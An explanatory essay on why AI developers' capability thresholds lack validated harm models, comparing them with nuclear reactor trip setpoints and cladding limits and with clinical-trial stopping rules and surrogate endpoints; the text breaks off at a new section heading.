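# Missing validated harm models behind AI capability thresholds

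## Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and harm models

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the developer has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards, slowing down or stopping. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published such thresholds in 2023 and 2024, largely for abilities that might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Nuclear reactors have a similar arrangement. When a reactor's power reaches a set level, the protection system shuts the reactor down, and operators don't have to work out what the reading means because engineers did that before the plant ran. AI developers still have to interpret their test results. If a new model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a test of practical virology, someone at the company must decide whether it makes an epidemic more likely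 than a model that scores 50%, by how much, and whether that is reason enough to hold it back.

Any stopping rule has four parts: a measured quantity, such as reactor power or a test score; a harm model; a setpoint; and a protective action. The harm model is an explicit causal account, with numbers where possible, that connects the quantity to a stated harm. Engineers use it to choose the setpoint, which is the reading at which the protective action starts. A harm model is validated once someone has checked it against outcomes, or against experiments that could have shown it wrong.

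AI developers already measure many quantities, many of them scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Their policies also specify actions to take when a threshold is reached. But they lack a validated harm model, and without one nobody can tell whether a threshold of 60% is too high or too low.

### Limits on ability and limits on risk

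Other industries often start from the harm and work backwards. They set a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability and size of a harm, whatever causes it. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

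In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take these figures as precedents and ask whether AI developers should adopt something similar. Such a limit might cap the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a given system to cause a given amount of economic damage. They answer yes, but with an important qualification.

Risk thresholds are defined in terms of harm, which is what society cares about. A model's capabilities are only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well everyone else has prepared. Risk thresholds account for all of these factors. They can also use the same units for different dangers, so that a company does not unknowingly become stricter about cyberattacks than about pathogens. And a company that sets its threshold in advance will find it harder to rationalize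 the risk as acceptable once the model is finished.

Applying a risk threshold requires an estimate of the risk, which is much harder to produce than a test of capability, and for advanced AI the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to count, and the worst outcomes are assumed to be rare, so we would learn little about them even from a good record. A company that must stay under a limit also has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the calculation depends so much on judgement that the company could easily do so.

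Koessler and her co-authors recommend that a company first state how much risk is too much. The company would then build a risk model (developers often say "threat model"), which traces the pathways from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass that limit without added safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on it. American nuclear regulators offer a partial precedent, because they use risk limits to help decide which safety measures to require of plants. While risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and her co-authors say the risk threshold should inform where the capability threshold is set but not determine it alone.

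The recommendation is sensible, but any error in the harm model carries over into the capability threshold. Let *c* be the test score, *R(c)* the estimated risk from a model with that score, and *R\** the risk limit. The function *R* is the harm model, and the capability threshold is the lowest score at which *R(c)* exceeds *R\**. Suppose, as an invented example, that risk doubles with every ten points on the test, the company's best estimate puts the threshold at 60, and the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, or about 33 points, so the right threshold could lie anywhere from 27 to 93. Even if the company can measure the score to within a point or two, it may still have very little idea whether it should stop.

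The indirect route does have a real, though procedural, advantage. The company makes the doubtful estimate once, in advance, when it can consult outsiders and add a margin, and does not have to repeat it in the week before a release.

Koessler and colleagues also observed that companies setting thresholds seemed mostly to consider whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict as easily as too loose. An ability that is alarming in principle may make little difference in practice, because the people who would misuse it cannot access the model or because defences have improved.

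Industry has settled on capability thresholds for similar reasons. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers founded, places them between two alternatives. Limits on training compute are easy to measure but a weak guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. Limits on risk are the most directly connected to social harm but the hardest to apply. The brief notes that aviation regulators could draw on empirical data and failure modes that engineers understood well, whereas AI has little history, may fail in new ways, and has effects that depend on how people use it. The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise", while conceding that on their own they can miss how people will use a system after release. Its members would be subject to any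 stricter limits, which is a reason to read the brief with some care, but Koessler and her co-authors, who work at a research institute, reached much the same ranking.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power came up again at the AI Action Summit in France, where the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought people from both industries together with AI developers. Their account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants gave two reasons for caution: AI systems are new and keep changing, with little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to list. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people in it started to discuss thresholds.

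That reply is fair about novelty, but it is a weaker answer to the point that language models are general-purpose. Reactor designers could at least start from one kind of machine and one main harm, the release of radioactive material, whereas a language model can contribute to many harms by routes that have little in common. Each would need its own harm model.

Experts seem to want harm models and to doubt that they exist. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in autumn 2024 and scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents agreed on average that threat models should inform capability thresholds (1.05), that the lack of accepted threat models is an obstacle (1.06), and that reliable methods for estimating risk are missing (1.23). The average was exactly zero on whether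 crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. But respondents on the whole favoured a pause when a model passes a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place (0.83).

The survey is two years old and its sample was not random. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 argument for risk thresholds. The answers still show one useful difference: respondents outside the private sector leaned towards deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08).

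### What developers have promised and what the law requires

Thresholds, previously a matter of company policy, became a public commitment in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and say what it would do if it reached one. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. But they may define thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, and each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The commitments are voluntary, and their text allows companies to change their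 approaches as the science develops.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials are to judge with technical tools including benchmarks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives the legislators' reasoning that thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. This is close to requiring a validated harm model, but a recital only explains a law and creates no duty. Article 51 does not make the presumption depend on anyone having shown that the prediction holds.

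A provider of such a model can follow the EU's code of practice to help show that it meets its obligations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires it to describe and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, including a set of risk tiers. Besides testing the model, it must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk and estimate it. Of the instruments in force or forthcoming, the code comes closest to requiring the middle part of a stopping rule. But the provider chooses how much risk to accept. This choice is constrained, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out, because the provider must fix the tiers beforehand and so cannot loosen its tolerance just before a release.

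The American statutes define the harm more precisely, though they are vaguer about everything else. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which became law in September, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person closely directs would therefore not meet the second condition, however much damage it caused.

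The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These definitions supply only half of a risk threshold, because they specify a severity but no probability beyond "foreseeable and material", which is not a number. Developers set the capability thresholds themselves. In both states a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and must then comply with it. Neither legislature named a test or a score, or required developers to explain how a model above the threshold would kill fifty people. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to stop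 only if its own framework says so. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. It may also change the framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The California and New York laws both settle a question that the theory leaves open. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the other resources they would have had, so measuring it requires specifying those resources. Koessler and her co-authors were unsure whether to include rival AI models. If they are included, each company can excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors'. Both laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models to which all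 these systems belong. A company therefore can't use this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

### Two faults that are easy to confuse

Critics of capability thresholds often conflate two problems that need separate fixes. One is that nobody has validated the link between a model's evaluation score and harm. The other is that the score understates what the model can do.

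The understated score is a problem of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. If the model that scored 60% on the virology test reached 80% once testers let it search the literature and reason for longer, the difference would be an elicitation gap, and a company with a capability threshold of 70% would have missed the crossing. Better elicitation would correct the score, but the developer would know no more than before about how many people a model at 80% would put in danger. Conversely, a company could have an excellent harm model and a threshold that follows from it, but fail to notice that its model had crossed the threshold because its testers gave up too early.

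Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, uses two terms from the social sciences. A measure is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. She treats the first version of Anthropic's safety policy as an attempt to use test results to measure catastrophic risk, which is unobservable, and argues that it falls short on both validity and reliability. The missing harm model is a failure of validity. Elicitation reduces reliability because the results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, which may not match a determined attacker's, and because users can add tools and computing time after release. It also reduces validity somewhat, because weak testing consistently lowers the score, making it a poor measure even of ability.

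Poor elicitation makes a developer continue when it should have stopped. Without a harm model, a developer can make the same mistake or stop over a capability that would have harmed nobody, and it cannot tell which mistake it is making.

A developer can narrow an elicitation gap by spending more on testing, but a harm model needs evidence that tests of the AI alone will not provide. Some of it comes from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model, though a volunteer who completes a laboratory step has done only part of what an attack requires. A harm model also needs evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would fail and how well defences would hold. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

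## How a nuclear reactor's shutdown setpoint is derived

Most American power reactors are pressurized-water reactors. Their fuel is fingertip-sized pellets of uranium dioxide, stacked inside long zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Water flows past the tubes under high pressure and carries the heat away to make steam elsewhere. The protection system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor by releasing the control rods, which fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

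Rated power is the highest power at which a plant's licence allows it to run, and the high-power trip on many of these plants is set at about 109% of that level. Engineers derive that figure by starting from the harm, a release of radioactivity, and working back towards the detector. Most steps rest on experiments or calculations. Where neither was good enough, engineers made a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

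### From a radioactive release to a safety limit

Nearly all the dangerous material forms inside the pellets. To reach the public, it has to get through the cladding, then the steel of the coolant system, then the containment building. Very little escapes while the cladding holds. If the reactor runs at too high a power, the main threat to the cladding is overheating at the surface of the rod.

A fuel rod normally sheds heat well, because small bubbles form on its surface, break away and let cooler water in. If the heat passing through the surface rises far enough, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. The film insulates the rod, and the cladding can become hundreds of degrees hotter in seconds. This is called departure from nucleate boiling, and the heat flow at which it begins is the critical heat flux. Engineers express the distance from it as a ratio:

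departure ratio = predicted critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux

A rod with a ratio of 2 could carry twice its present heat before the film formed.

Theory does not predict the critical heat flux accurately enough, so researchers measured it on bundles of electrically heated rods. They raised the power until the surface temperature jumped, and repeated this at many combinations of pressure, flow and water temperature. They fitted a formula to the results. Its predictions differ slightly from most of the measurements, so a rod with a predicted ratio of critical to actual heat flux of 1 would have about an even chance of being past the limit.

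The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually requires a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod does not depart from nucleate boiling. The probability accounts for the scatter of test results around the formula. The confidence level accounts for researchers knowing that scatter only approximately, because they ran a limited number of tests.

Suppose the measured values match the formula on average, with a standard deviation of 8%. With unlimited tests, 95% of results would lie above a line 1.645 standard deviations below the prediction. With several hundred tests, the confidence requirement raises the multiplier to about 1.75. The true critical heat flux could then be as low as 1 − 1.75 × 0.08 = 0.86 of the prediction, and the lowest acceptable ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.16. Limits for real fuel are often close to that.

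Researchers validated this link in the harm model directly, by comparing predictions with measurements hundreds of times and counting the misses. The link is also conservative, because a fuel rod that briefly departs from nucleate boiling does not necessarily fail.

Operators have no gauge for the ratio, so engineers translate it into quantities they can measure. An unofficial study guide to the Salem plant in New Jersey, the Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, describes the resulting chart of permitted combinations of power, pressure and coolant temperature. If the reactor goes outside the permitted combinations, operators have one hour to bring it to hot standby.

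Such a boundary is a safety limit, which Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) defines as a limit on an important process variable that is necessary to protect the barriers against an uncontrolled release. If a reactor crosses a safety limit, its owner must shut it down, look for the cause and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. The owner must also derive the plant's specifications from its safety analysis and summarize the reasons for them. In the NRC's example, if the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the limit in the specifications is also 1,325.

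### From the safety limit to the instrument

Section 50.36 requires the owner to choose an automatic setting that starts the trip early enough to correct the problem before the reactor exceeds its safety limit.

How much earlier depends on how fast power can rise and how long the trip takes. Engineers simulate faults, such as a malfunction that pulls control rods out of the core, and include the circuit delay and the time the rods take to fall. They assume that the trip begins at a power called the analytical limit, commonly about 118% in plants built by Westinghouse, and check that the departure ratio stays acceptable throughout. According to the analysis, the cladding survives if the trip begins by the time true power reaches this limit.

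But a detector can read low. If it showed 113% when the true power was 118%, a trip set at 118% would come too late. The NRC's guidance on instrument settings, Regulatory Guide 1.105, therefore has owners estimate measurement errors and leave room for them between the analytical limit and the setpoint.

Independent errors seldom all point the same way at once, so adding them up would overstate the total. Engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares instead:

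E = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Here is an example with invented errors, in percentage points of rated power. Shifts in the pattern of neutrons inside the core can put the detector off by 4 points. The heat measurement that technicians calibrate it against may be wrong by 2, the electronics may drift by 1.5, and the technicians may be 1 point out when they set the trip. Then

E = √(16 + 4 + 2.25 + 1) = √23.25 ≈ 4.8

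and the highest acceptable setpoint is 118 − 4.8 = 113.2%. A plant with its trip at 109% has another 4.2 points in hand. It could not go a great deal lower, because power fluctuates a little in normal running and a trip at 102% would keep shutting the plant down for no good reason.

The formula works only if the errors are independent. If the first two had a common cause, engineers would have to add them before squaring, which would raise the total to √(36 + 2.25 + 1) ≈ 6.3 points and lower the highest acceptable setpoint to 111.7%. Engineers subtract an error that always pushes the reading down in full, instead of including it under the square root. They can do this because they know its size from calibration, whereas AI developers don't know the size of an elicitation gap.

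Many plants have four separate power detectors and shut down automatically when any two reach the setpoint, so one broken detector can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. Section 50.36 also requires the owner to test and calibrate the equipment and, if the automatic system does not work properly, to take action, which may include shutting down the reactor.

### Where 2,200°F and 17% came from

A trip stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6% of full power. If a large pipe has broken and the water has escaped, that heat is enough to wreck the core. Plants therefore have emergency pumps and tanks that refill the reactor, and a second set of limits applies to these systems.

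*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, Section 50.46) limits cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced when hot cladding reacts with steam must stay below 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as necessary.

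These figures apply to calculated accidents, and nothing in the plant trips at 2,200°F. The owner simulates pipe breaks of many sizes and locations and has to show that the worst of them stays within the limits.

The figures came out of a dispute. In tests on a small electrically heated model in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water left through the break without reaching the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued interim criteria in 1971 with a limit of 2,300°F, then held public hearings from early 1972 into 1973. At the hearings, the Union of Concerned Scientists, other critics and several of the government's own laboratory scientists questioned the industry's calculations.

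Much of the evidence on cladding came from fairly simple experiments. Hot zirconium takes up oxygen from steam and turns brittle. Researchers heated short lengths of tube in steam, plunged them into water as the emergency system would, and recorded which ones shattered. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they also cut oxidized tubes into rings and squeezed them slowly to see whether they bent or cracked. The 17% limit on oxidation is based roughly on where the rings stopped bending. Rings that had been hotter than about 2,200°F could crack after less oxidation, so the Commission limited the temperature too.

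The ring test was stricter, since some tubes survived the plunge into water with no ductility left. The Commission chose to preserve ductility because a real accident would also shake and twist the rods, by an amount that nobody could calculate. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, says there are still "no absolute metrics" for how much ductility or strength would be enough, because no credible analysis of the loads exists. The NRC argues for requiring some ductility because brittle cladding might shatter under a small load, while even slightly ductile cladding resists fracture.

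The best-known limits in reactor safety, on cladding temperature and oxidation, are stand-ins for what regulators want, a core that stays coolable. The NRC calls them "surrogate metrics" in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), its reply to a petition against the limits. Experiments firmly link temperature and oxidation to brittle cladding, but the inference from brittle cladding to a core that water cannot cool rests more on engineering judgement.

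### Pessimism in place of knowledge

In the early 1970s no large pipe had broken in a working power reactor, so nobody could say how one would break. Regulators made assumptions meant to be worse than almost any real accident. They assumed that the largest pipe in the coolant system snaps completely and water pours from both ends, that the plant loses its outside electricity at the same moment, and that the most important single piece of emergency equipment also fails. Owners could count only on equipment built to the highest safety grade, and the prescribed calculation added 20% to the standard estimate of decay heat at the time.

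Researchers later tested the whole sequence at the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho, a small working reactor in which they simulated broken pipes. They ran the first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, almost five years after the limits took effect. The cladding stayed much cooler than the pessimistic calculations predicted, partly because water rewetted the rods early. Once results like these were available to check computer models against, the NRC amended section 50.46 in 1988 to let owners use realistic calculations, provided they compared them with experiments and accounted for the uncertainty. An owner that later finds errors or makes changes that move the calculated temperature by more than 50°F must report them within 30 days.

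Regulators therefore started with a cautious guess and relaxed it when they had data. This approach works only if someone knows which direction is dangerous and there is a worst case. Both conditions hold for a pipe, which can at worst break completely and whose diameter is in the drawings. The worst case is much less clear for an AI model that might help someone make a weapon, because nobody has an upper bound on how many people would try or how capable they would be.

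Even for pipes, the estimated probability of the worst case depends partly on expert judgment. The NRC asked a panel of specialists to estimate how often pipes of different sizes would break, and published the results in 2008. For pressurized-water reactors, at the cautious end of the panel's estimates, the break size expected once in 100,000 reactor-years was 6 to 10 inches across. To allow for what the panel had left out, the NRC raised the cutoff to the size of the largest pipe attached to the main coolant loop.

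The NRC says its staff have since checked those estimates by running fracture calculations for four of the original pipe systems, consulting two members of the first panel again, and comparing operating experience before and after 2004. The newer record gave lower frequencies for large breaks. These estimates have been checked considerably more than any AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, but they began as expert judgement, and the large breaks have never happened. The record consists of cracks and leaks, so estimating the frequency of a rupture from it requires a model.

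### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. Within about ten seconds the reactor shut down automatically because of the high pressure, as its designers had intended.

The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

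Emergency cooling started automatically within minutes, but the operators turned it down because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the top of the coolant system. They had been trained to avoid filling the system completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They had not been prepared for a leak at the top of the pressurizer, which makes the level there rise while the reactor is losing water. The core boiled partly dry, and about half of it melted.

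The trip had worked, and so had the emergency pumps, which would probably have kept the core covered if the operators had left them alone. The safety analysis included small breaks and made severe assumptions about equipment, such as pumps failing to start. It did not include the possibility that operators would turn down working pumps for reasons that seemed good to them.

A setpoint protects only against accidents that show up in the measured quantity, and only as far as a trip can stop them. The same limits would apply to an AI threshold based on an excellent harm model for one kind of attack. A developer could comply with it fully and still miss a route to harm that nobody had modelled.

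A wrong harm model is much less dangerous when other barriers back up the trip, and here they limited the damage. The containment building held, and the NRC puts the highest whole-body dose to any individual at about 0.1 rem. It compares this with 25 rem, the reference value it uses when assessing a plant and its site. That assessment assumes major core damage, a containment leaking at the maximum permitted rate, unfavourable weather and a person standing at the site boundary in the middle of the plume for two hours.

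### High-burnup fuel and the limits on cladding

The cladding limits came from tests on the fuel in use at the time. Since then, owners have left fuel in the reactor for longer to get more energy from each tonne of uranium. This energy is called burnup and is measured in gigawatt-days per tonne. Higher burnup has changed the fuel in two ways that were not foreseen when the limits were set.

Cladding corrodes slowly in hot water and absorbs some of the hydrogen that the corrosion releases. Experiments that the NRC began in 1997 at Argonne National Laboratory and with foreign partners showed that this hydrogen makes the metal turn brittle sooner in an accident. The agency now says that the limits of 2,200°F and 17% "may not always ensure" that cladding stays ductile after the emergency water arrives.

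The pellets change as well. In a 2006 test at the Halden reactor in Norway, researchers put a piece of fuel rod with a burnup of 91.5 through a simulated loss of coolant. The cladding swelled and burst, and a large quantity of fuel came out. More than 40% of the fuel material was nearly powder. The NRC says no earlier research had given reason to expect fuel to escape this way. The rod's burnup was far above the American limit of 62, but the agency now recognizes a risk of the same behaviour above about 55.

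The hydrogen discovery means the limits may be too high, which lowering them could fix. The escaping fuel is a worse problem for the harm model because the cladding stretches and bursts while it is still ductile, and limits designed to prevent brittleness don't prevent this.

Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to replace the two limits with a cap on the number of rods that burst, set at 1% of the core in a small break and 10% in a large one. The NRC agreed that the existing limits do not prevent fuel from escaping at higher burnup, but it rejected the petition in 2025, partly because Meyer had not given a technical basis for 1% and 10% or shown how the caps would prevent brittle failure. Based on its own studies, the agency predicts that 1 to 3% of the fuel might escape in a large break at burnups it now permits. It considers this a limited amount that would not threaten cooling on a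 large scale.

The refusal is defensible, since a new number without evidence would not obviously be better than an old one with partial evidence, but the slow pace is hard to defend. The NRC's researchers recommended new limits in 2008. The agency proposed them in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and its staff sent a final draft to the commissioners in 2016. The commissioners returned it eight years later, in April 2024, with instructions to take more account of risk. Meanwhile, the staff have assessed the operating plants every year and say they remain safe.

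The July 2026 proposal combines the correction with a relaxation. Owners could choose to follow a new section, 50.46a, which would require them to deal with the embrittlement findings. In return, they could use best-estimate calculations to analyse breaks larger than the panel's dividing line, without assuming that outside power is lost or that another piece of equipment fails at the same time. They would still have to show that the plant could cope with a break in the largest pipe.

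Some owners could use the freed margin to run at higher power, as long as the changes together added no more than about one in a million per year to the chance of core damage. For plants that switched, the temperature limit would move from the regulation into guidance, which the agency can change more easily. Owners could also choose to stay under the old section and its numbers.

The proposal is motivated partly by better evidence and partly by speed, since it carries out a presidential order to accelerate licensing. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine. Some of the conservatism probably is unnecessary, given the evidence from LOFT and decades of operation. But pessimistic assumptions also cost companies money, which gives those companies a constant incentive to argue that the assumptions are no longer needed.

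The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November 2026 as the due date for a final rule. By July, Nieh expected the commissioners to review one around the end of the year or early in the next. At the end of October, Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. So the new cooling rule was still a proposal, and the limits of 2,200°F and 17% were still law.

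## Clinical trials: stopping rules and measures that stand in for health

Reactor engineers can't wait for a release of radioactivity before they act, so they need a harm model to connect power with damage. Clinical trial investigators can often count the harm itself. In a trial of a heart drug, they randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment) and compare how many die in each group. If clearly more die on the drug, they can stop the trial without knowing what caused the extra deaths.

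However, some of the difference between the groups will always be due to chance, and the more often somebody checks the results, the more likely they are to mistake a chance difference for a real effect.

### Repeated looks at the data

When two groups are the same size, a rough test divides the difference in deaths by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

z = (deaths in one group − deaths in the other) ÷ √(total deaths)

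With 60 deaths on the placebo and 40 on the drug, z = 20 ÷ 10 = 2. If the drug did nothing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally accept that rate of false alarms, so investigators who looked at the data only once and saw this result would report a benefit.

Few investigators in large trials wait until the end, because nobody wants patients to spend years on the worse treatment. But if they apply the same 1.96 at every look, the false alarms add up. University of Washington course notes on trial monitoring give a rate of 8.3% for two equally spaced looks. For five looks it is about 14%. (Five separate groups of patients would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The real figure is lower because each look includes all the earlier deaths, so successive values of z tend to be similar.)

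Statisticians deal with this by asking for stronger evidence at each look, so that the false alarms over the whole trial still come to 5%. The best-known boundary, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is strictest at the start. For look number *k* out of five, the trial stops if z goes beyond 2.04 × √(5/*k*):

| Look | Share of planned deaths | z needed to stop | Chance of such a z at that look if the drug does nothing |
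|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The boundary amounts to a fixed difference in deaths between the two groups. Suppose the investigators plan for 400 deaths and look at the data after every 80. Multiplying each z by the square root of the number of deaths so far gives about 41 every time, so the trial stops if, at any look, one group has had about 41 more deaths than the other. That takes a split of roughly 60 to 20 after the first 80 deaths, but only about 220 to 180 after all 400.

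In *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, the investigators planned to analyze the results after 90 and 180 deaths as well as at the end, after 270. The two earlier analyses raised the number of patients they needed only from 546 to 560.

### Who decides to stop

If the doctors in a trial knew which treatment was ahead, they might recruit or treat patients differently. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, might also be tempted to change the analysis. So a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, usually reviews each group's results during the trial, and almost no one else sees them.

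The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends a committee of clinicians and at least one statistician, none with a financial stake in the outcome. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The committee should agree to a written charter, including the criteria for stopping early, before it sees any results and ideally before the first patient enrols.

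The committee then makes a recommendation, and the sponsor decides whether to follow it. Sponsors almost always do, according to the University of Washington notes. The FDA says a committee can usually recommend stopping a trial for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit. If the drug seems to be working, however, the committee may want a more precise estimate of a side effect before patients lose the treatment.

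Even the boundary is usually advisory. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft that regulators and drug companies wrote together through an international council, says investigators should always state the expected rule in advance, but it generally recommends statistical methods that let them depart from it. In its example, investigators plan to continue with whichever of two doses works better, then find that the doses work about equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The draft also recommends nonbinding rules for stopping a trial for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit, because the decision "is usually not an algorithmic process".

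Statisticians can allow this freedom because a boundary for benefit limits what investigators may claim. Investigators raise the rate of false alarms if they announce success before z reaches the boundary, but not if they continue the trial after z has crossed it. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent*, the protocol for a malaria trial in Kenya, plans one interim look, after 528 infections. It allows the trial to continue even if the result crosses the boundary for benefit, because the committee that will assess the repellent's public health value advises against stopping early for success.

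Clinical trials set a measure and a limit in advance, but crossing the limit seldom stops a trial automatically. The monitoring committee can weigh the crossing against everything else it knows. This is more than a promise to think about it later because the committee's members do not profit if the trial continues.

### Surrogate endpoints and how to test them

Counting deaths can take years and thousands of patients. Investigators often use a surrogate endpoint instead, a measure such as blood pressure or tumour size that changes sooner and stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial that uses a surrogate again needs a harm model, because someone has to show that changing the surrogate changes the outcome.

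The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard in 1989. By his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes in a review of these methods, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
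- Once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells you nothing more about the outcome.

If *S* is the surrogate, *Z* the treatment and *T* the outcome, the last condition is P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*). For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure, and treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure have strokes equally often, then the drug's whole effect on strokes seems to pass through blood pressure. If the treated patients have strokes more often, the drug is also doing something else that measuring blood pressure won't detect.

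This last condition is very hard to establish. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that one trial rarely has enough patients. A trial that finds no remaining treatment effect may simply have been too small to detect one. The condition can also hold without any causal link between the surrogate and the outcome, because another factor, such as how ill the patients were at the start, may affect both. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns of a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes worse.

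Later statisticians, Marc Buyse prominent among them, turned to meta-analysis, which combines many trials. Each randomized trial supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (*a*) and its effect on the outcome (*b*). The researchers plot one against the other and fit a line:

b = intercept + slope × a

If the trials lie close to the line fitted to their effects on the surrogate and the outcome, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If the trials are scattered, the surrogate doesn't predict the treatment's effect, even when it correlates strongly with the outcome among individual patients. Each trial compares randomized groups, so differences in how ill the patients were cannot easily explain the relationship across trials.

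LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, does well on this test in trials of statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients have about a fifth fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events for each millimole per litre that statins lower it. But researchers can estimate this relationship only after counting, in many trials, the outcomes that the surrogate was supposed to replace. The estimate is also based on the treatments in those trials, so it may not hold for a drug that works differently.

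### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

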